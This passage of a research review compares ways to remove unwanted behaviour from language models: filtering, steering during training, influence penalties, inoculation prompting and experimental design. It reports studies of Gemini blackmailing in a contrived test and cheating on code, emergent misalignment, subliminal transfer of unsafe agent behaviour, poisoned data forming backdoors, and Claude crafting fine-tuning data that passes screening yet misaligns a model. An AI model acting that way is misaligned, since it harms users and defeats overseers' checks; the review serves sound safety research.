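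The habit of validating feelings fits this explanation less well. Rosser and Lee's tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught it, yet filtering the fine-tuning data did not remove it. So a behaviour can be hard to filter out even when the data taught it.

#### Limits of the small setup

The experiment used a shortened form of fine-tuning that trained a small set of added weights. The resulting model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Models that were worse assistants tended to score lower on the behaviours. This could hide a modest effect of filtering or create a false one, as it did for ethical frameworks.

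The judge may also have performed worse because its instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, even though the documents it needed to find were about feelings. Nearly the same instructions worked on the financial mixture, but the bad examples there were much easier to recognise.

Six of the seven behaviours are also not harms in the usual sense, and the seventh, refusal, is a safeguard. The experiment suggests that a filter may not remove a habit spread across the training data, but it does not show that filtering fails against harmful behaviour in general.

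### Steering towards the trait during training

A persona vector can also be useful when the developer keeps the bad data. In *preventative steering*, one of the methods Bhalla and colleagues compared with filtering, the developer adds the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This pushes the model *towards* the bad trait while it learns. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it.

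Grant and colleagues examined how this works in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the vector, training on "evil" answers pushed the activations further along the evil direction, but with it, training pushed them the opposite way. Removing this part of the training signal weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the protection.

A model fine-tuned on intensely evil answers had an evil score of 91.7 out of 100 without protection and 33.3 with it. On milder data, protection lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length hardly helped.

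The protection also interfered with harmless learning. In another test, the evil answers were all in capital letters, a habit the model should still have been able to learn. Without protection, 99.4% of its text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% with protection at the same steering strength. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the evil and the capitals too.

The drawback was smaller when Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Steering during training brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model to reach the same hallucination level left accuracy at 37%.

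Both studies measured a few chosen traits, but steering can also change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations, which also made the models much easier to attack. In the smaller Qwen model, steering during training cut the attack success rate from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score stayed above 77%. When the trait was sycophancy, steering a Llama model raised the attack success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes in attack success. Each result comes from a single training run.

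### Penalising influential tokens

Influence scores can also be used in the training algorithm. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) first used them to filter training data, to reduce toxic language. Removing up to 10% of the pretraining documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by a third, but made the model much worse at predicting text.

They then scored single tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, which kept common words from scoring highly. They selected 2% of all tokens and trained new models to make those tokens *less* likely. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

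| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Filtering with a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| RAD (decoding with a reward model) | 13.8% | not reported |
| Influence scores and penalty | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| The same, with DPO | 4.8% | 22.6 |
| The same, with RAD | 2.0% | not reported |

The combinations are complementary. The product rule assumes that each method removes the same proportion of toxic output in combination as it does alone, and it predicts rates of 4.8% with DPO and 1.5% with RAD. DPO's result was close to the prediction, while RAD removed slightly less than predicted. However, adding DPO did not help a Llama model of similar size, whose rate rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

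The new method chooses text using influence scores instead of a toxicity classifier, and it penalises that text instead of deleting it. The comparison with filtering therefore does not separate the effects of these two changes. Penalising the text that the toxicity classifier chose would have shown how much the influence scores contributed.

### Does this replace filtering, improve it or make it cheaper?

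Probes, persona vectors and influence functions only rank examples, so they don't replace filtering. When the bad content is visible in the text, they don't clearly improve filtering either, since a judge that reads the examples chose better in both Rosser and Lee's and Epifano's experiments. The strongest evidence for an improvement is Paulo and colleagues' result. When every example looked harmful, influence scores identified the ones that contributed most to misalignment, though removing them lowered it by only 5 points.

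Simple directions save computing time more clearly than influence functions do. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues' vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, excluding the time needed to estimate H. Epifano used a high-end processor for nearly 12 hours to compute influence and related scores, and spent a few dollars on a judge.

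Rosser and Lee found that the judge needed more resources than influence functions for scoring many documents for several behaviours. A probe needed far fewer than either. Fine-tuning new models to check whether the filters had worked took more resources than any of the scoring.

A developer might save more by reusing one model's scores for another. Coalson and colleagues found that a model with 160 million parameters could pick out toxic tokens for models several times larger. For emergent misalignment, Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model worked less well on another, and the two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated. Toxic words are probably much the same for every model, while the examples that change a model's character may depend on what it has already learned.

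## When filtering fine-tuning data does not remove a behaviour, what does?

Replacing the answers that teach a behaviour can remove it when deleting them does not. In experiments on Google's Gemini, replacing the answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts with other models' answers stopped two unwanted behaviours, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A developer can also keep the answers and change what the model learns from them, for example by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompt. Such methods work well on traits that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, but less reliably on those that models pick up from ordinary data.

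### Where Gemini's behaviour comes from

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual data. The team then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

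The two kinds of model gave similar shares of unsafe answers and needless refusals, cheated about as often on a programming task, and made similar choices in ethical dilemmas. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but warned against assuming the same of other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Commenters on the post raised two fair objections. One suggested that the result may mean only that Google's reinforcement learning does little for safety. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining, which the experiment did not measure.

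### Seven reasons a filter might fail

If fine-tuning data teaches a behaviour, removing the examples that show it should help. Yet Rosser and Lee found that this hardly worked for most of OLMo 3's habits, and the Gemini team ran into the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) lists seven possible reasons:

- **Mild examples.** Some of the remaining answers show the trait too faintly for a filter to notice.
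- **Subliminal learning.** The remaining answers pass on the trait even though their content has nothing to do with it.
- **A persona from pretraining.** The model has already read about what Gemini is like, and fine-tuning teaches it that it is Gemini.
- **A persona from fine-tuning.** The remaining answers still fit the kind of assistant that would have the trait.
- **Gaps in the prompts.** No training prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
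- **Odd prompts.** The choice of prompts, such as nothing but trick questions, makes the model generalise strangely however good the answers are.
- **A fixed trait.** Pretraining has settled the matter, and no fine-tuning data would change it.

To narrow these down, the team studied three traits. Gemini expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year. It also used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

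### Changing the teacher

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. The original answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the team generated new ones with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models.

The model still doubted the date and still blackmailed after training on Gemini's answers, but did neither after training on the original answers. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. That counts against the explanations based on prompts or a fixed trait, at least for these two behaviours. Negative emotion, however, declined when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

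The team then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating those prompts separately.

| Prompts with a date in an answer | All other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Gemini's answers | Original answers | Yes |
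| Original answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as before |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts where one of the answers involved role-play. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so a model that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail.

When a developer drops the prompts, the model has no example of what to do in such cases and seems to follow the pattern of Gemini's remaining answers. Replacing the answers gives it examples of different behaviour. This fits with *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding examples of well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than removing text about AI. Replacing answers changes only the training text, so it is still data curation, and the Gemini result is evidence against filtering but not against curation in general.

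These results are preliminary, and replacement has drawbacks. The developer needs a teacher model that lacks the trait, and the new teacher may have other unwanted traits. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also warns that training on another model's outputs can damage a model's abilities, though mixing in harmless answers from the model itself helps preserve them.

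A developer can also write examples of good behaviour from scratch. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing desired traits, then on invented chats that showed them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in the training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

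Subliminal learning would be the hardest of the seven explanations to deal with, because a filter that reads the text has nothing to find. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, in work that *Nature* published the following year. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves owls.
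2. Have it continue sequences of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to owls, even subtly.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest, starting from the same model as the teacher.

A control student is trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl prompt. If only the student trained on the owl-prompted model's numbers comes to prefer owls, the preference must have passed through the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

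#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that the effect should occur under certain conditions, including a shared starting model. A simplified version of the argument takes a teacher that acquired its trait through a small amount of training instead of a prompt. Let Δ be the resulting change in its weights, and let *g* describe how one of its outputs, say the next number in a sequence, responds to small changes in each weight. The training has then shifted that output by *g* · Δ. A student that learns to copy the new output moves its own weights in the direction

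*s* = (*g* · Δ) *g*.

Comparing this with the teacher's change gives

Δ · *s* = (*g* · Δ)² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the output is about. If Δ is (2, 1) and *g* is (1, −1), the output shifts by 1 and the student's step *s* is in the direction (1, −1). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but Δ · *s* is 2 − 1 = 1, so the student has still moved towards the teacher and gained a little of the trait. A student that started from different weights would respond differently to the same numbers, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

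#### How far the effect reaches

Stricter filters don't necessarily stop a teacher model from influencing its students. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) replaced every number the teacher had chosen with a fixed schedule, so that only the commas, spacing and list length still came from the teacher. The students still differed depending on their teacher, but in an unexpected direction, as students of the teacher that preferred ravens became keener on snails.

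*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour can pass from a teacher agent to a student trained on filtered records of the teacher's work. The biased teacher wrote much shorter plans than the ordinary model, but this does not seem to explain the transfer, because students of control teachers that wrote in the same terse style stayed close to normal in tests with several turns. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the records and the behaviour still passed on.

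There are also signs that the effect is limited. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's broad properties, but mostly does not pick up a planted habit of refusing whenever a trigger appears.

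Google DeepMind's team doubts that subliminal learning explains its results, because traits passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash even though the two models have different starting weights. The most likely remaining explanations are mild examples and a persona from fine-tuning, but the team could not tell which is right. Either would fit *Imprinting* (2026), in which students that learned a task from a teacher also shifted towards the teacher's attitude to harm.

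A filter can also fail because someone has designed the data to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to produce fine-tuning examples that would pass a screening system like Anthropic's own but still misalign a small model trained on them. Claude succeeded after repeated attempts.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

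Developers who can neither find the harmful examples nor replace them can use inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait in front of the training examples, fine-tuned as usual, and then tested the model without the instruction.

In the simplest test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering other questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

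Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives the training answers a low probability. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it (both figures are invented). The training loss, −log *p*, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, so training is less likely to make it do so everywhere.

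Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these invented facts worked only after the model had learned the facts.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", sharply reduced it for three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tests, and eccentric tastes in art and music. For insecure code, a prompt about writing code with subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. The prompt stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so a developer who also wanted secure code would have to fix the training examples.

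#### When the trait comes back

The model can still show the trait if a prompt resembles those used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this with data that led models to identify as Adolf Hitler. During training, the inoculation prompt told them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifies as Hitler, no system prompt | 0% |
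| Identifies as Hitler, with the inoculation prompt | 90% |
| Misaligned answers, no system prompt | 2% |
| Misaligned answers, with some other prompts | 13% |

Models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time, so under some prompts the inoculated models were no better. A developer can't solve this by blocking the exact wording of the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tends to bring the trait back when it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That similarity predicted the trait's return better than any resemblance between the text of the two prompts.

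Stronger prompts tend to protect better, but in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) many of them failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refused to follow them. Asking the model to act as "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

A developer must also decide which examples get the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared two approaches: giving the prompt to every example, and giving it only to examples that showed the unwanted trait while the rest got a neutral prompt. The selective approach reduced leakage of the trait on average across six set-ups, but increased it in one and weakened the wanted behaviour in another.

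Adding clean examples can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting data. A developer who screens each dataset separately could miss this.

### Finding out what preference data teaches

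A developer can only inoculate against a trait after identifying it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire looked for unwanted lessons in preference data before any training took place. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits a model's activations into recognisable features, and applied it to the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci:

1. They grouped features that tend to be active together, such as those for religious texts.
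2. They sorted the pairs of answers by subject, ignoring which answer the raters had preferred.
3. For each subject, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones.
4. They subtracted the same figure for all other subjects.
5. They kept only the differences that pointed the same way in both halves of the data, and ranked them for a person to inspect.

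Step 4 matters because preferred answers may be longer and so show more of almost every feature. Suppose features for refusal are active in 10 percentage points fewer preferred answers than rejected ones when the subject is weapons, and in 2 points more elsewhere. The difference is −12 points, which suggests the data discourages refusal where a developer would most want it. (The figures are invented.)

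The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on Dolci. A second version of the audit, which started from the subject of the prompt, accounted for only 58%, partly because some kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data. But it found problems that a broad search could miss. On questions about physics, for example, the data rewarded agreeing with users' mistaken ideas. On sensitive subjects, it rewarded adding links, and the trained model made up nearly all the links it gave.

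### One operation in four places

The theory by which Bhalla and colleagues treat filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping as equivalent assumes that each quality raters like multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. In logarithms, the factors add up:

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + (1/β) Σ log *c*ᵢ + constant,

where *c*ᵢ is a classifier's score for quality *i* and β limits how far the model may drift.

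Suppose that training makes correct answers twice as likely and cheerful ones three times as likely, relative to the alternatives. An answer that is both becomes six times as likely. A developer who wants only the correctness has to get rid of the factor of three:

- Reward shaping divides it out by subtracting a cheerfulness score from the reward.
- Inoculation prompting and steering supply it from outside, so that the model has only the factor of two left to learn. Once the developer removes the prompt or the steering, the cheerfulness goes too.
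- Filtering removes the examples that favour cheerfulness, so the factor never arises.

The account depends on the qualities being independent. If cheerful answers also tend to be polite, cancelling one will partly cancel the other.

#### Five planted traits

To compare the methods, the researchers planted five traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by altering 5% of the supervised examples and 5% of the preference pairs. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance, and a habit of mentioning goblins. The altered data was enough to make the model mention goblins in half of its answers on one set of tests.

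All four methods substantially reduced the traits when applied during preference training, though to different degrees. Removing single tokens was less reliable than the other methods for every trait except mentioning goblins. A filter can delete the word "goblin", whereas formality is a property of the whole answer.

The test provides little evidence about removing whole examples. Bhalla and colleagues did not test that method because they knew exactly which examples they had altered, and deleting those would have recreated ordinary training. A filter with perfect labels would therefore have matched or beaten the algorithms, but nobody has such labels for real data.

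### Are planted traits too easy?

Planted traits come from a distinct set of examples, while natural ones may have many sources. Planted traits can also leave traces that natural ones don't. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that if planting a behaviour gives the activations an obvious signature, methods that look inside the model will have an unfair advantage.

Bhalla and colleagues' own results support the objection. They tried to stop a model from learning four behaviours that the audit found in Dolci: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links. Even with the best method for each behaviour, only the inventing of links changed by a statistically reliable amount.

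One reason filtering can fail is that the model may have already learned the behaviour from earlier training data. In the fan fiction case, the researchers filtered out the matching preference examples, but the behaviour still increased during preference training. They then found many more such examples in the earlier supervised data. Similarly, the model was already inclined to flatter users before it saw any preference data, so the methods had little to cancel.

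But some natural behaviours can be changed. Token filtering and reward shaping largely reversed the model's increasing use of bold type, tables and emoji, though trying to reduce one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Reward shaping also restored refusals of harmful requests, which training on Dolci had weakened. It was the only method that did so fairly consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without making them refuse more harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues point out that filtering can only remove what the data would teach, whereas reward shaping can penalise a behaviour more than the data rewards it, and so teach the opposite.

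Gemini's doubts about the date also arose naturally, and replacing 7% of the answers removed them. Success seems to depend on whether a developer can isolate the behaviour in the data, which is almost guaranteed when researchers plant the trait. The objection is most serious for inoculation prompting, because nearly all the evidence for that method comes from traits that researchers chose or datasets they built. When Bhalla and colleagues tried it on the weakened refusals, they got no consistent improvement and dropped it from the comparison.

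## How should an experiment decide which approach works better?

An experiment should train models on several versions of the data, apply the algorithm to each at several strengths, and compare results for models that used the same amount of computing and lost the same amount of useful ability. No published study appears to do all of this. Glarou and Jaggi come closest. In their smallest models, they varied the strength of suppression with and without a filter, and plotted how hard each model was to retrain against how much general ability it had lost. But they pretrained each model only once and did not count the extra computing that suppression needs.

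### Choose one harm and one decision-maker

Toxic language, social bias, dangerous knowledge and habits picked up in fine-tuning respond differently to the same methods, so each needs its own experiment. The right comparison also depends on who will act on the result.

| Who decides | What they can change | Result that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A company that runs its own model | Data and algorithm | Harm rate with every safeguard in place |
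| A company that releases its weights | Data and algorithm, though others can remove some safeguards | Harm rate after an attacker has fine-tuned the model |
| A user of someone else's model | Algorithm and fine-tuning data | Harm rate of that particular model |

A user cannot retrain a model to see how filtering its training data would have changed it, but can test models that others have trained. O'Brien and colleagues released versions of their model with several combinations of filtering and circuit breaking, so anyone can test them with new prompts or attacks.

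The experimenter also has to decide how many attempts count. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of at least one in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 2.5% over 25 attempts and nearly 100% over 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers per request, 74% led to at least one. Counting over many attempts sometimes changed which model ranked as safer, so the experimenter should set the number of attempts beforehand, based on how persistent real users are likely to be.

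### Fill in the whole grid

A two-by-two table shows whether two methods work together at one setting of each, and a larger grid also shows whether the answer depends on the settings. For toxic language, the rows could be four training corpora: the original, a mildly filtered version, a strictly filtered version, and a version with as much text removed at random as the strict filter removes. The columns could be no steering and three strengths of steering, making 16 cells.

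The random removal shows whether a filter lowers the harm rate by removing toxic text in particular or just by removing text. If a random cut lowers the rate as much as the filter does, using the classifier to choose the text added no benefit. Rosser and Lee included this control, and without it some of their filters for OLMo 3's habits would have looked effective. Ideally, the randomly removed text should also match the filtered text in source and length. Otherwise, a filter that mostly deletes long forum posts might seem to work by removing toxicity when the change in style actually lowered the harm rate.

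Every model in the comparison should then train on the same number of tokens. Experimenters can make up for the removed text by repeating a little of what remains, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or by drawing replacements from a larger pool.

The change to the algorithm also needs a control. For steering, the control could be a random vector of the same length. For a method that involves further training, it could be the same amount of training on neutral text, since Meade and colleagues' results suggest that further training on Wikipedia changes bias scores by itself.

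The grid needs fewer pretraining runs when the algorithm is applied after pretraining, because all the cells in a row can share one pretrained model. Five repetitions of the 16 cells then take 20 pretraining runs. A method applied during pretraining, such as Glarou and Jaggi's suppression, would need 80.

### Tune both sides with equal effort

Using the same training settings for every dataset can favour one of them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reversed which version produced the better model.

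Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step on the test loss:

change in loss ≈ −η (*g*ₜ · *g*) + ½ η² *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

Here η is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient on the training data, *g*ₜ is the gradient on the test data, and *H* describes how sharply the test loss curves. The first term measures how well the training gradient aligns with the test gradient. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at high learning rates it can outweigh the first and change the ranking.

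Wang and colleagues recommend tuning each dataset separately with the same budget. Changes to the algorithm should get that same budget. An experimenter who tries 20 combinations of strength and layer for steering should also try 20 combinations of classifier, threshold and learning rate for filtering. The experimenter should choose the best settings using practice prompts that don't appear in the final test, because whichever of 20 settings scores best on a set of prompts does so partly by luck.

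Attacks need tuning as well. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that undid the safeguard with the least text. If they had used a single rate for all models, one safeguard could have looked durable only because that rate was poorly suited to attacking it.

### Compare whole trade-off curves

Almost any method can lower the harm rate further by sacrificing more of the model's general ability, so comparing one setting of each method is weak evidence of which works better. Suppose an experiment gives these invented results, with loss of ability measured in points on a general test.

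| Setting | Harm rate | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mild filter | 30% | 0.5 |
| Strict filter | 20% | 2.0 |
| Weak steering | 32% | 0.3 |
| Strong steering | 15% | 3.0 |
| Mild filter and medium steering | 17% | 2.0 |

Strong steering has the lowest harm rate but reduces ability the most. To compare steering with the strict filter at the same loss of ability, 2.0 points, we can draw a line between the two steering results. Steering's harm rate at that loss would be 21.3%, slightly worse than the filter's 20%. The combination does better than either here, with a harm rate of 17% for the same loss.

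The combination has to beat each method used alone at the strength the allowance permits. Schick and colleagues' combination of clean text and weak self-debiasing would fail this test.

A method's benefit can also level off as its strength increases. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression at low strengths made a model much harder to retrain, with little loss of general ability. At high strengths, it reduced general ability much more and added little resistance to retraining. Someone who tested only a high strength would therefore underrate the method.

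A general test score isn't enough to measure ability, because a model can keep the same score on exam questions while starting to refuse harmless requests or writing worse about minorities.

The experiment should also compare approaches that use equal amounts of computing. Suppression adds about 2% to the computing needed for pretraining, so it should be compared with a filtered model that trains 2% longer. An output filter that generates up to four candidates should be compared with other ways the developer could use that computing, such as a larger model.

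### How many outputs does each cell need?

Take the invented example in which the harm rate is 40% with neither method, 30% with either one and 22% with both. If each cell contains *n* independent outputs, a measured rate *y* has a variance of *y*(1 − *y*)/*n*. The interaction combines all four rates, so their variances add up:

variance = (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) / *n* = 0.8316 / *n*.

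The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is the square root of this variance. With 1,000 outputs per cell, it is 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point interaction the experiment is meant to detect.

Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the detection), so

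*n* = 2.8² × 0.8316 / 0.02² ≈ 16,300 outputs per cell.

The same method gives the numbers for two related questions.

| Question | Outputs per cell |
|---|---|
| Is the combination better than one method alone (22% against 30%)? | about 470 |
| Does it fall short of the sum of the two reductions (22% against 20%)? | about 16,300 |
| Does it beat the product rule (22% against 22.5%)? | about 151,000 |

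A researcher who wants to measure the additive interaction therefore needs about 35 times as many outputs as a developer who only wants to know whether to use both methods.

These figures assume independent outputs, but if a model answers each prompt ten times, its answers to the same prompt will resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the experiment needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many outputs. Using the same prompts in all four cells offsets some of this increase, because a prompt that easily provokes harmful outputs in one cell tends to do so in the others.

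### Why repeated training matters more

The calculation also leaves out the randomness of training. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two seeds can produce models that behave differently.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between training runs by about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

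Let σ be the standard deviation between training runs, *R* the number of runs per cell and *n* the number of outputs per run. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the interaction is

√[(4σ² + 0.8316/*n*) / *R*].

Only the second term shrinks with more outputs. If σ is 2 points, a single run per cell leaves the interaction with a standard error of at least 4 points, even with a billion outputs. This is a reason to distrust small interactions in studies that trained each model once. Detecting the 2-point interaction would take about 32 runs per cell, which is not feasible for pretraining.

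#### Comparing each model with itself

An experimenter can remove much of this noise by applying the algorithm to the same pretrained models that serve as its baseline. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, demonstrated the benefit with 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. They measured the correlation between each model's reading of pronouns and the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the models, so a comparison of two single models could have produced almost any result.

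They then trained each model further on text with swapped pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Comparing each model before and after this training made it clear that the drop was more than chance.

They also pretrained 25 new models on swapped text from the start, which reached 0.19. To judge the difference between 0.26 and 0.19, they recalculated it 1,000 times on random samples of the models and occupations, with repeats allowed. The difference reversed in 0.5% of the samples when they redrew only the models, 5.3% when they redrew only the occupations, and 13.2% when they redrew both. Rebalancing the data from the start may therefore be better than adding rebalanced data later, but there were too few occupations to establish this, even with 50 models.

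When repeated runs cost too much, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few saved versions of a single run. This is a rougher guide because those versions share a seed.

A user choosing an algorithm for one finished model has less need to repeat pretraining than a developer who wants to know what a training method will do the next time it is used, because the user wants to know how that particular model behaves.

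### From small runs to large models

Twenty pretraining runs of a leading model would cost far too much, so most runs in the grid have to use small models. Developers already work this way. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project ran just over 1,000 small experiments to decide how often to train a large model on each of 200 kinds of text.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. In about 80% of comparisons between two datasets, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* operations. They scaled *N* and *D* together, so the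 150-million-parameter model needs about 2% as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter model.

They also fitted scaling curves of the form

loss = *A* / *C*^α + *E*,

where *C* is the computing used for training and the other letters are constants to estimate. A second curve converted the loss into test accuracy. None of the eight versions they tried picked winners more efficiently than simply ranking the small models.

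Small models often can't do a task at all, which hides differences between datasets. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several tests by measuring the probability a model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A safety experiment could similarly measure the probability of a harmful continuation.

Wang and colleagues found another remedy, training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.92 with those of larger models whose settings they had tuned, compared with less than 0.75 at ordinary rates. Both studies measured general prediction and knowledge, and ranked datasets without adding a safety algorithm. It is unknown whether their results carry over to harm rates.

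Ranking the approaches is also not enough when the size of the effect changes with model size. A developer then needs a curve relating the two, and should check it by leaving out the largest model and predicting its result. In Glarou and Jaggi's three smaller models, suppression multiplied the text needed for retraining by 3.05, 4.07 and 13.53, relative to filtering alone. A straight line fitted to these points on log-log axes predicts a factor of about 24 for the model with 1.03 billion parameters. The measured factor was 20, with a slightly weaker suppression setting.

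That is a good prediction for a model twice the size of the largest one used in the fit. The same line predicts a factor of more than 2,000 for a model with 100 billion parameters, but that prediction isn't reliable without training a model much closer to that size.

### Measurement traps

#### The same classifier filters and grades

Suppose the same classifier filters the training data and grades the model's outputs, but doesn't recognise sarcastic abuse. The abuse stays in the corpus and the model learns it. The classifier then marks the model's sarcastic abuse as harmless, so the filter appears to work perfectly.

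*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Researchers used the API to filter training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. It also supplied labels for other classifiers and some detoxification methods.

The experimenter needs a grader trained on independent labels, which different software doesn't always provide. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective API, was trained on data released by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, so it probably shares some of Perspective's errors. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a related problem, which is that they used the same classifier to filter their corpus and to select some of the test documents. They reduce the risk by also using outside tests, such as PubMed papers and medical exams.

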